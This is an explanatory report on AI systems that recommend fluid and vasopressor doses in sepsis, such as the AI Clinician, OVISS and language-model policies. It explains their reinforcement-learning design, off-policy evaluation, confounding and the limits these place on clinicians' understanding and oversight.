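# AI sepsis treatment systems: reduced clinician control and understanding, and what this means for oversight

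## What do AI sepsis treatment systems do, and are they in use?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's abnormal response to an infection damages its own organs, sometimes far from the infection. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to a federal estimate cited by HealthDay (2026). Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and use fluids and blood-pressure medication to keep enough blood flowing to the organs. Several research groups have built AI systems that learn from old intensive-care records how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to recommend for a given patient.

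### Fluids, vasopressors and the dispute about the balance

In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, blood pressure falls so low that organs may not get enough blood. Clinicians raise it in two main ways. They give intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution called a crystalloid, to add volume to the circulation. When fluid alone is not enough, they give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels.

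The standard reference for this treatment is a set of international guidelines that a 69-person panel revised in March 2026. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests giving at least 30 millilitres of crystalloid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. If blood pressure stays low, the clinician starts a vasopressor, with norepinephrine as the first choice. The clinician then adjusts the dose to keep mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) near 65 mm Hg, or between 60 and 65 in patients aged 65 and over. If the norepinephrine dose keeps rising, the panel suggests adding vasopressin, and after that epinephrine.

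Much of the evidence behind these recommendations is weak. The panel rates the evidence for the 30 mL/kg figure as low certainty, for giving fluid before vasopressors as very low, and for the 65 mm Hg target as moderate. After the first few hours, there is no standard amount of fluid. For patients who have had their 30 mL/kg and still have poor blood flow, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. It asks clinicians to keep reassessing, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether the heart pumps more when extra blood returns to it.

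*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how AI information affects sepsis decisions, explains that too little fluid can leave organs short of blood, while too much can collect in the lungs and other tissues, and clinicians may later have to remove it with diuretics. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) identify mismatched treatment as the main risk. Some patients in shock have relaxed blood vessels and no shortage of fluid, so giving them another litre doesn't treat the problem. Relying on vasopressors instead also has a drawback, because patients who get them early tend to use more intensive care.

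Large trials have not settled whether early vasopressors with less fluid work better than giving more fluid first. *Early restrictive or liberal fluid management* compared the two approaches in an American trial of 1,563 patients at 60 centres, and Nguyen and colleagues report similar mortality in the two groups. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 1,000 emergency patients, appeared less than three months after the new guidelines. The early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first day. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group.

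Peter Jones, who led the trial in New Zealand, concluded in MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient. One specialist who commented on the paper thought the debate could now be put aside. Another, an intensive-care specialist, objected that the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in deaths, and that death was more common with early vasopressors, though not significantly so.

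Equal averages could mean that the balance makes little difference to anybody, or that extra fluid helps some patients and harms others, and the effects cancel out. A system that tailors doses has much to offer only if patients differ in this way. There is some evidence that they do. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, in which clinicians gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and those patients needed organ support for a shorter time. However, the clinicians tailored treatment using bedside examination, not software.

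### Detecting, recommending and delivering

AI tools for sepsis do one of three jobs, and the risks differ a good deal between them.

A detection tool uses a flag or a risk score to warn that sepsis may be present or may soon develop. It leaves treatment entirely to the clinician.

A treatment recommender proposes a treatment or dose, usually for a patient already known to have sepsis. The best-studied example, the AI Clinician, recommends fluid and vasopressor doses together. Komorowski and colleagues published it in 2018. Anthony Gordon, the senior author, explained in Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that guidelines offer general advice, while the system is meant to find the best option for each patient. Other recommenders are narrower, such as the OVISS model, which addresses only when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. Its developers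 used records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*.

A delivery system would go further and run the infusion pump itself, without waiting for a clinician to order each change. Simple versions exist. MedPath, a website that reproduces trial registry entries, lists a pilot of automated norepinephrine in 10 to 12 intensive-care patients, including some with sepsis. The investigators aimed to keep blood pressure within 5 mm Hg of a preset target for more than 85% of the treatment time. *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* reports a randomised trial in 53 patients after major abdominal surgery. Like a thermostat, these controllers adjust the infusion to hold a target that someone has already chosen. They do not decide whether the patient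 needs fluid instead.

A system that recommends sepsis treatments could in principle control an infusion pump directly. In IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, Aldo Faisal, one of the AI Clinician's developers, imagined such a system as a doctor "relentlessly watching over you". The article adds that a human would certainly oversee it in some way.

Clinicians can check a sepsis warning more easily than a recommended dose, which matters for oversight. If a detection tool flags a patient, the doctor can examine them, send blood cultures, measure lactate and see over the next day whether they had sepsis. But if the doctor gives a recommended dose and the patient dies, nobody can observe what a different dose would have done to that patient.

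### Learning from treatment that has already happened

The AI Clinician and OVISS both use reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over a sequence of decisions. In these systems, the state is a summary of the patient at a given moment, built from things like vital signs, laboratory results and past treatment. The action is the treatment chosen, such as a certain volume of fluid with a certain dose of vasopressor. The reward is a score for the outcome; developers might assign a high score if the patient survives and a low one if the patient dies. The result is a learned policy, a rule derived from data that assigns a treatment to each patient state.

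The method is appealing mainly because it considers the total effect of a sequence of treatments. A large bag of fluid may improve blood pressure within the hour and still be a mistake, because it may later fill the lungs and push the patient towards a ventilator. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja, in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, write that the method suits intensive care because of this sort of chain of effects. A model that only predicts can estimate the risk of low blood pressure, but it does not show whether fluid, a vasopressor or both would be the right response.

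Developers train nearly all of these systems on stored records of past care, because software can't be allowed to learn by trial and error on septic patients as it can in games. Sabounchi and colleagues say that studies of this kind should be treated as a source of hypotheses until the policies have been tested on new patients. The OVISS results show why that caution is reasonable. UMEM's *Time to Add Vaso?* reports that the model would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors had done so in 31%. Patients whose care happened to match the model's rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81). But no doctor in those records was following the rule, and these patients may have differed from the rest in ways the records do not capture.

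### What hospitals use in late 2026

Detection tools are in everyday use. One prominent tool is the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University researchers developed and the company Bayesian Health sells. HealthDay reports that health systems including the Cleveland Clinic have deployed it since 2023, and that dozens of hospitals have deployed it in total. Johns Hopkins announced in May 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the tool. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists the decision date as 30 April.

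The FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which uses 115 items from a patient's electronic record and updates within an hour of new data. It displays "Sepsis Risk High" when it calculates that an adult is likely to have sepsis or to develop it within 24 hours. Clinicians are not supposed to rely on the flag alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it. The device does not recommend fluids or drugs, so its clearance is not approval of AI that chooses sepsis treatment. Bayesian Health notes that the clearance applies to the flagging device, which is one part of a broader platform.

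The evidence on patient outcomes with TREWS is large-scale and prospective, but not randomised. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which septic patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Medical Device Network adds that the system caught 82% of sepsis cases. The study compared deaths among patients whose clinicians responded promptly with deaths among patients whose clinicians did not. Those groups may differ in other ways, since a clinician may respond faster when the case is clear-cut or the ward is quiet. The university's claim, relayed by HealthDay, that the tool "has already reduced deaths by nearly 20%" is therefore stronger than the study design supports. Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness across the field, where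 the studies linking AI sepsis prediction to fewer deaths are observational or compare hospitals before and after adoption.

Treatment recommenders are much further from routine use. A limited search on 4 December 2026 found no hospital using a learned fluid and vasopressor recommender outside research, and no registered, running or finished randomised trial of one. A hospital could still be using one without publicising it. But the search results are consistent with a May 2026 review by Nguyen and colleagues, which lists the lack of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier to adoption.

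The AI Clinician has come closest to use, through two registered studies in British hospitals. In the first, XP1, the system was to run in "shadow mode" at two hospital trusts, with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty and compared with what doctors did. A second stage would show clinicians the recommendations to test whether they found the tool acceptable and whether the technology worked, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. An ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in January 2022, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* still lists the study as enrolling.

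The second study, XP2, moved to the bedside. A copy of its registry record at Syfrah (2023) describes the system running in real time in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would say whether the suggested dose looked right, too high or too low, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. This feasibility study had no comparison group, so it could not have shown whether patients do better.

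It is hard to tell from the registry whether XP2 ever took place. Syfrah lists a start date of February 2023 and an end date of June 2023, but these are planned dates, since the investigators last updated the record in February. The site lists the study's status as unknown, while MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists it as not yet recruiting.

Two other trials are easy to mistake for tests of a treatment recommender. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic trial that is recruiting 300 patients with septic shock to compare early with standard vasopressin. Software in the electronic record assigns patients to the two groups, but the timing depends on their norepinephrine dose, not on a learned policy. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Point of Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* describes an intensive-care study in which a chatbot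 gives doctors diagnoses and treatment suggestions when a patient is admitted but does not adjust sepsis doses hour by hour.

### A dose without a reason

A doctor who doubts the 30 mL/kg guideline can look up how the panel graded the evidence and decide that the patient is an exception. With a learned policy, the doctor may have nothing comparable to look up. This problem is usually called opacity, meaning that a person cannot tell how or why a system reached its output.

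Suppose a hospital did install a treatment recommender. A 71-year-old woman with pneumonia and a history of heart failure has already had two litres of fluid, and her mean arterial pressure is 57 mmHg on a moderate dose of norepinephrine. The doctor raises the patient's legs, sees her heart pump more strongly, and decides to give another half litre. The system recommends no more fluid and a 50% higher dose of norepinephrine. It may have found a pattern among thousands of earlier patients with weak hearts, or it might have agreed with the doctor if someone had entered the result of the leg raise in the record. The screen shows the two recommended doses but no reason the doctor can check, and she has a few minutes to choose.

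## How does such a system arrive at a dose?

In the AI Clinician, the two doses on that doctor's screen would come from a lookup table. Each of its 750 rows gives one combination of fluid and vasopressor doses for a group of patients in a similar condition. At the bedside, the software only finds the row closest to the patient's condition and reads off the doses. Much earlier, when the developers built the table from old patient records, they settled almost everything a doctor might want to question. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes how they built it.

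### Turning patients into states

The developers built the system on 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which covers hospitals across the United States. Many of these hospitals had recorded drug doses too incompletely to use, so the developers excluded 331 of eRI's 459 intensive care units, leaving 79,073 admissions.

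They also left out patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment. When a doctor turns off a vasopressor because a patient is beyond help, the record shows a dose of zero followed by a death. The algorithm would have counted that as a dosing decision that went badly.

For each patient the team extracted 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluid and vasopressors already given. In the Boston data these ran from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The team then divided each record into four-hour windows and averaged or added up the readings in each one, which loses detail. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure drops to 45 mm Hg for 20 minutes and stays at 75 for the rest of the window. The average is 72.5, which looks fine. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies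 for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, accepts that four hours is coarse and calls it a first compromise between the data available and the need to capture sudden changes.

A table can't have a row for every combination of 48 numbers, so the team grouped similar four-hour snapshots with a method called k-means. It places a chosen number of centre points among the snapshots and assigns each snapshot to the nearest centre, then repeatedly moves the centres and reassigns the snapshots until the groups stop changing. Each group becomes a state. The team wanted many states so that patients in the same state would be broadly alike, but with more than 1,000, some states would have held very few patients.

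Even with 750 states, the training data average only about ten snapshots for each treatment in each state. The training set had 13,666 patients, whose records averaged about 14 windows each. That makes roughly 197,000 snapshots, or about 260 per state, divided among 25 possible treatments. Doctors use some treatments more often than others, so common ones have many more than ten snapshots and unusual ones have fewer.

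### Treatments and rewards

Each action combines a level for the total fluid given in the four hours with a level for the highest vasopressor dose in that period. Level 1 means no dose. For each treatment, the team divided the nonzero doses in the records into four equal-sized groups to form levels 2 to 5. With five levels of each treatment, there are 25 possible actions. The vasopressor figures below are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, with other drugs converted to the equivalent dose of norepinephrine.

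| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

The system recommends a dose level and expresses it as the median dose within that level. The top levels are wide, so the model does not distinguish between a doctor who gave 600 mL of fluid and one who gave two litres.

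The reward is simpler still. A patient's record ends with +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. There is no credit along the way for restoring blood pressure or urine output. Komorowski and colleagues defended this choice in 2019 by pointing to trials in which treatments improved such short-term readings and patients went on to do worse. But a single score at the end is a blunt instrument. If a patient dies on day 60, the −100 attaches to the three days of doses in the record, whether or not those doses had anything to do with the death. (In a later version, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, added penalties for certain hazardous doses.)

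### Finding the policy with the highest value

The team modelled sepsis care as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions with uncertain results. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states, here the 750 patient states plus two end states, death and discharge.
- A is the set of actions, here the 25 dose combinations.
- T(s′, s, a) is the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will next be in state s′.
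- R(s′) is the reward for arriving in state s′, which is zero until the record ends.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The team set it at 0.99, so late deaths matter nearly as much as early ones.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and treatment, not on how the patient got there. A patient who is recovering and a patient who is getting worse may pass through the same state, and the model then predicts the same prospects and recommends the same dose for both.

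The team estimated the probabilities in T by counting. If 100 patients in a state received a certain treatment and 30 of them were in state 12 four hours later, the probability of moving to state 12 is 0.3. The team discarded any transition that occurred fewer than five times to restrict the system to treatments that doctors use fairly often.

To check the model, the developers simulated 2.5 million patient records using these probabilities and the doctors' usual choices. Komorowski and colleagues report that 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' own treatment, but the check did not test what would happen under different treatment.

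To compare policies, the team needed to know how good it is for a patient to be in each state. The Bellman equation gives the answer:

V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ T(s′, s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s), the value of state s, is the total discounted reward expected for a patient in that state if doctors follow the policy π from then on. π(s, a) is the probability that the policy selects treatment a in state s. The first Σ sums over all the treatments, and the second sums over all the states the patient might reach next. The brackets contain the reward for reaching the next state and the discounted value of being there.

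The equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow it, so the one reward at the end affects the value of every earlier dose, including the first. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a treatment has a 0.7 chance of leading to a state worth 50 and a 0.3 chance of leading to a state worth −20, with no immediate reward. The treatment is then worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20), or about 28.7.

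To find the best policy, the algorithm starts with a random one. It calculates the value of every state under that policy, then switches each state to the treatment with the highest value. Those switches change the values of the states, so the algorithm recalculates them and repeats both steps until no switch improves the policy. The final set of choices is the learned policy.

The system can choose a treatment based on very little evidence, as another invented example shows. In one state, doctors gave treatment A to 200 patients, of whom 160 survived, and treatment B to 10 patients, of whom 9 survived. For simplicity, each patient's record ends right after this decision.

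Value of A = (160 × 100 − 40 × 100) ÷ 200 = 60

Value of B = (9 × 100 − 1 × 100) ÷ 10 = 80

The policy picks B based on ten patients. If one more of them had died, the two treatments would have tied at 60. With nine survivors out of ten, the true survival rate on B could plausibly be from about 56% to over 99%, but the algorithm compares only the averages. The rule about rare transitions may not help because, taken literally, it would delete the single death under B, since one is fewer than five, and raise B's value to 100.

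Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the system, have responded to the worry that it favours unusual treatments. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the treatment it recommends. This is somewhat reassuring, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had chosen it. Treatment B, which 10 of 210 patients received, would fall below that 5% threshold.

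### Estimating how the policy would perform

Nobody had treated a patient according to this table, so the team had to judge it from the records of patients whose doctors had made their own treatment decisions, an approach called off-policy evaluation. The team used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the table.

At each step of a patient's record, the method divides the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. It multiplies these ratios over the whole record to get the patient's weight. Then it multiplies each patient's outcome by their weight, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights.

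The AI Clinician recommends exactly one treatment in each state, so a single disagreement would multiply a patient's weight by zero. To avoid losing so many patients, the team evaluated a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and does something else 1% of the time. A disagreement can still reduce the weight sharply. If doctors choose a certain other treatment half the time, and the softened policy spreads its 1% evenly over the 24 treatments it doesn't recommend, then one use of that treatment divides a patient's weight by 1,200.

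Take three invented patients. Two survived and one died, so their returns are +100, +100 and −100. Their weights are 4, 0.25 and 0.75.

Estimated value = (4 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 100) ÷ (4 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 350 ÷ 5 = 70

The plain average of the three returns is 33, so the new policy looks much better than what the doctors did. But the first patient supplies 80% of the total weight. If that patient had died, the estimate would have been −90. A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 25 ÷ 16.625, or about 1.5 patients.

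The method can also select for healthier patients. Critics of the AI Clinician noticed that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that a no-drug policy is scored only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They said their own policy does not benefit in this way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

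### What the AI Clinician's developers found

The team built 500 versions of the system, each from a different grouping of patients, and tested each on the 20% of Boston patients held out from training. They also resampled the test patients many times for each version to see how much its estimated value varied. They kept the version with the highest lower confidence bound, which favours a policy that scores consistently well over one with a high but uncertain average. Picking the best of 500 versions still tends to overstate its value, so the test on the separate eRI patients matters more.

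In that test, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, and the doctors' treatment had a value of 56.9. The test used death in hospital as the outcome instead of death within 90 days, because the second database did not record later deaths.

The size of that gap is a reason for caution. A survivor with a full 72-hour record earns 100 points, discounted over 17 steps to 84.3. The AI Clinician's estimated value is therefore about what it would score if nearly every such patient lived, yet 16.4% of patients in the database died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of work on new treatments had failed to reduce deaths from sepsis. An estimate that rests on a few heavily weighted survivors would produce the same estimated value.

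The estimates also depend on how the model groups patients. When the team kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 groupings, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of them.

The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have raised that to 30%. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest when the actual dose nearly matched the recommended one, and rose as the gap widened in either direction. The recommended doses may have been better, but the same pattern would appear if the patients who received unusually large or small doses were sicker to begin with.

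In their 2018 paper, the developers called for trials with real-time data, and in 2019 they described the system as nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly.

### What later designs let a clinician see

Because the AI Clinician's policy is a table, a hospital could in principle use software to show a doctor which state her patient falls into, how many earlier patients were in it, and how they fared on each treatment. Imperial College London's *The AI Clinician* provides the code, although the eRI test data are not publicly available in full. Even with this information, a doctor could find the state hard to interpret, because it is a point among 48 variables with no clinical name such as "fluid overload".

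The developers ranked the variables that best predicted the system's recommendations. This ranking is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Komorowski and colleagues agree that it does not explain the system's advice for an individual patient.

The OVISS model is easier to question because it covers a single decision. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Every hour it recommends either starting vasopressin or not starting it. Its reward combines survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose, so a clinician can at least see the goals and object to them. The four most influential inputs were the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine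 dose and the lactate level, all of which doctors already look at.

A doctor could also compare the model's general tendency with her own practice. In 10,217 patients from other hospitals, the model would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, while doctors who used vasopressin started it at 0.37. Using weighted importance sampling, the study estimated that the model scored 31 points higher than the doctors on its reward scale (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The model's rule was linked to fewer deaths, but a blanket rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock was not, which suggests that the model had learned something more specific than "start early".

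The mortality result, however, depends on how the researchers set up the model. Kalimouttou and colleagues report that it was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. They also had no data on the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted by CHEST Physician, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

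In OVISS, the developers still decide what counts as a good outcome. Tan, Chan and colleagues tried to learn this from what doctors write in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). They used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. A large language model read each patient's discharge summary and graded the whole course of the illness from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means the patient died after a rapid or possibly avoidable decline, 3 means survival with severe unresolved problems, and 5 means a good recovery. Three clinicians also graded 150 of the summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with them was 0.910 and their agreement with each other was 0.917.

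The researchers then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each combination of patient state and treatment, so that patients with better grades would accumulate higher totals. The network turns the difference between two totals into a probability that one patient did better than the other:

P(i did better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two patients' total rewards, and exp is the exponential function. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the grades. It gives more weight to pairs whose grades are far apart and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment.

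A second network learned a dosing policy from these rewards. Tan and colleagues compared it with policies trained on survival or on standard measures of illness. They could not rank the policies by estimated value because each used a different reward, so they looked at how patients fared when their doctors' doses differed from each policy's. The note-based policy did about as well on deaths as the one trained on survival alone, and better on recovery. Each standard deviation of disagreement with it was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

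Patients whose care was closer to this policy also received less fluid and vasopressor, but that is weak evidence that the policy is more efficient. The policy favours low doses in milder cases, so high-dose treatment will tend to differ from it almost by definition.

This design makes the system's goal easier to inspect but its choice of dose harder to inspect. A clinician can read the five grades, the discharge summary, and the language model's short reason for its grade, and decide whether she would have judged the case the same way. But she can no longer look up the patient's state in a table, because the patient's variables go straight into a neural network. Another neural network produced the note-based reward.

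Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, had a language model propose the dose itself. They trained it on the Boston records to imitate doctors. The model receives 20 variables as labelled text, with each reading marked as normal or abnormal. It gives a probability for each of 25 dose combinations instead of writing free text. This allows off-policy evaluation, which requires the probability that the policy would choose each treatment.

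Imitation alone would reproduce what doctors already do, so a separate numerical model, the critic, estimates how well each treatment works in the long run. The software draws eight proposals from the language model and picks the one with the highest estimate, favoring treatments on which the critic's two internal estimates roughly agree. This can turn a minority choice among doctors into the usual recommendation. For example, if the language model gives a 20% probability to the treatment that the critic ranks first, that treatment has an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of appearing at least once in the eight draws.

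On 500 Boston patients held out for testing, the policy scored 0.881 and the doctors 0.667, on a scale where certain survival is worth at most 1. The difference was 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). The method used to estimate these scores combines a model's predictions with importance weights, and it has the same weakness as the three-patient example. When the researchers removed the preference for treatments on which the critic's estimates agreed, the policy scored 1.022, which is above the maximum possible score. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from doctors' practice. In 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, where they tested only the vasopressor part of the policy, the difference was 0.058 and the interval included zero.

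The language model did not improve the recommendations. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary numerical model trained to imitate doctors, the critic's selection raised the estimated value in much the same way. The language model adds an interface that a clinician can read, with named measurements, a probability for every dose, and a written rationale beside the recommendation.

Another language model writes that rationale after the software has chosen the dose, without access to the critic's estimates, so the rationale doesn't give the actual reason for the choice. The model was trained on machine-written explanations of doctors' past decisions. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the text describes the visible evidence and does not reconstruct the calculation. In their example, the system recommends continuing fluid at the highest level for a patient who has stable blood pressure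 and normal lactate and has already received a lot of fluid. In their mock-up, a reviewer lowers the dose to the smallest non-zero level. The reviewer can do so because the patient's readings are on the screen. The rationale would be a poor guide, since the same model would have written one for any dose the critic picked.

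## What stays hidden from clinicians and developers?

The system's recommendation for that 71-year-old woman rests on thousands of choices that doctors made years earlier. If the hospital gave her doctor the code, all 750 rows of the table and a free week to study them, the doctor would learn a lot about how the system reached its dose. She still would not learn the reasons for those earlier choices, such as why one Boston doctor gave a patient an extra litre of fluid while a colleague did not give it to a patient whose chart looked the same.

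Some of the information behind the system's choice of dose is hidden only from the clinician, who could understand it if someone showed it to her. Other information is hidden from developers too, at least until they look for it. Where past doctors didn't record their reasons, nobody can recover them from the data.

### The model, the state and the reward

In the newer designs, a developer can print every number in the neural network and still be unable to say why it favours a certain dose for a certain patient. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warned that opaque policies like these deny experts the chance to spot errors. The AI Clinician mostly avoids this problem because it uses a lookup table, but it has difficulties at an earlier step, when the software assigns a patient to a state.

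The grouping method, k-means, usually starts from randomly placed centre points, so two runs on the same data can group patients differently. To test how much this matters, Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements of sepsis patients into 100 groups, learned a treatment policy, and repeated the process four times with new random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

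The AI Clinician has more groups, and its developers picked one version out of 500 by a stated rule, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. Still, a doctor who reads "no more fluid" can't tell whether the other 499 versions would have given the same advice, though the developers could find out by running them.

A state also leaves out some information. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* applies the same general method to steroid doses. It acknowledges that its state only approximates the patient's real condition and may not capture factors such as earlier treatment, clinicians' judgment and control of the infection's source.

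The reward is easier to inspect. A clinician who had it could read it in a minute, and might well disagree with it. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret AI studies, examines the reward in OVISS, the vasopressin model, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. The guide objects that these weights have no empirical calibration and that small rewards can add up over a long stay. Without discounting, 20 dose reductions would cancel the penalty for one death. This is a risk in the design, and no fault has been demonstrated. Still, a doctor who sees only "start vasopressin" can't tell how much of the advice comes from expected survival and how much from expected reductions in norepinephrine.

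### Reasons that nobody recorded

Doctors give some patients more fluid than others for reasons, such as how ill the patient is, that often also affect who survives. Statisticians call this confounding.

| Patients | Survived with little fluid | Survived with more fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Severe | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All | 82 of 100 (82%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

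Patients given more fluid survived more often than those given less in both the mild and the severe groups, but less often overall. This happened because doctors gave more fluid mainly to the severely ill, who were more likely to die on either treatment.

If the software can distinguish mild cases from severe ones, it compares patients of similar severity and recommends more fluid for both groups. But if whatever worried the doctors was never recorded, the software can't make that distinction and puts all 200 patients in the same state. With the AI Clinician's reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, little fluid then scores 64 and more fluid scores 34, so the system recommends little fluid for everybody.

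The estimated survival rate under this policy is 82%, compared with the 74.5% that the doctors achieved across all 200 patients. If severity is the only difference between the groups, the true rate under the policy is 70%, because 90% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones would survive. The policy would therefore do worse than the doctors, despite its higher estimate. A larger database with the same gap would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

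*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with simulated sepsis patients. They hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status from an algorithm and let it learn a treatment policy from the remaining data. Three methods of estimating the policy's performance all greatly overestimated the reward it earned on new simulated patients. The researchers could discover the error only because they could test the policy in a simulator.

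In a hospital, the missing factor might be a doctor's overall impression of how ill a patient is. Nguyen and colleagues, who give this example, say that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true. Gottesman and colleagues add that no statistical test on the records can prove that researchers have measured every confounder. Developers therefore have to ask clinicians what guides their decisions and check whether the data contain it. A doctor at the bedside knows her own concerns about a patient, but she doesn't know which concerns influenced the decisions used to train the system.

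The problem is worse where nearly all doctors do the same thing. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest organ-failure scores. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The algorithm had hardly any untreated patients for comparison, so it favoured an option doctors had rarely or never tried over treatments with known bad results. A doctor would probably catch this error, because advice to do nothing for a patient in deep shock would be startling.

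### The AI Clinician's early critics

Three of the AI Clinician's developers (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) also co-wrote the Gottesman paper, which appeared months before the AI Clinician paper. So the developers knew about many of these problems from the start.

The Gottesman paper also undercut a finding that the AI Clinician's developers later used as evidence, that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual dose nearly matched the recommended one. Gottesman and colleagues graphed mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for a policy that picks treatments at random and for one that never treats anybody, and both produced the same U shape as the learned policy. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest ones, so even a bad policy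 seems to have the lowest mortality where doctors' doses match its recommendations.

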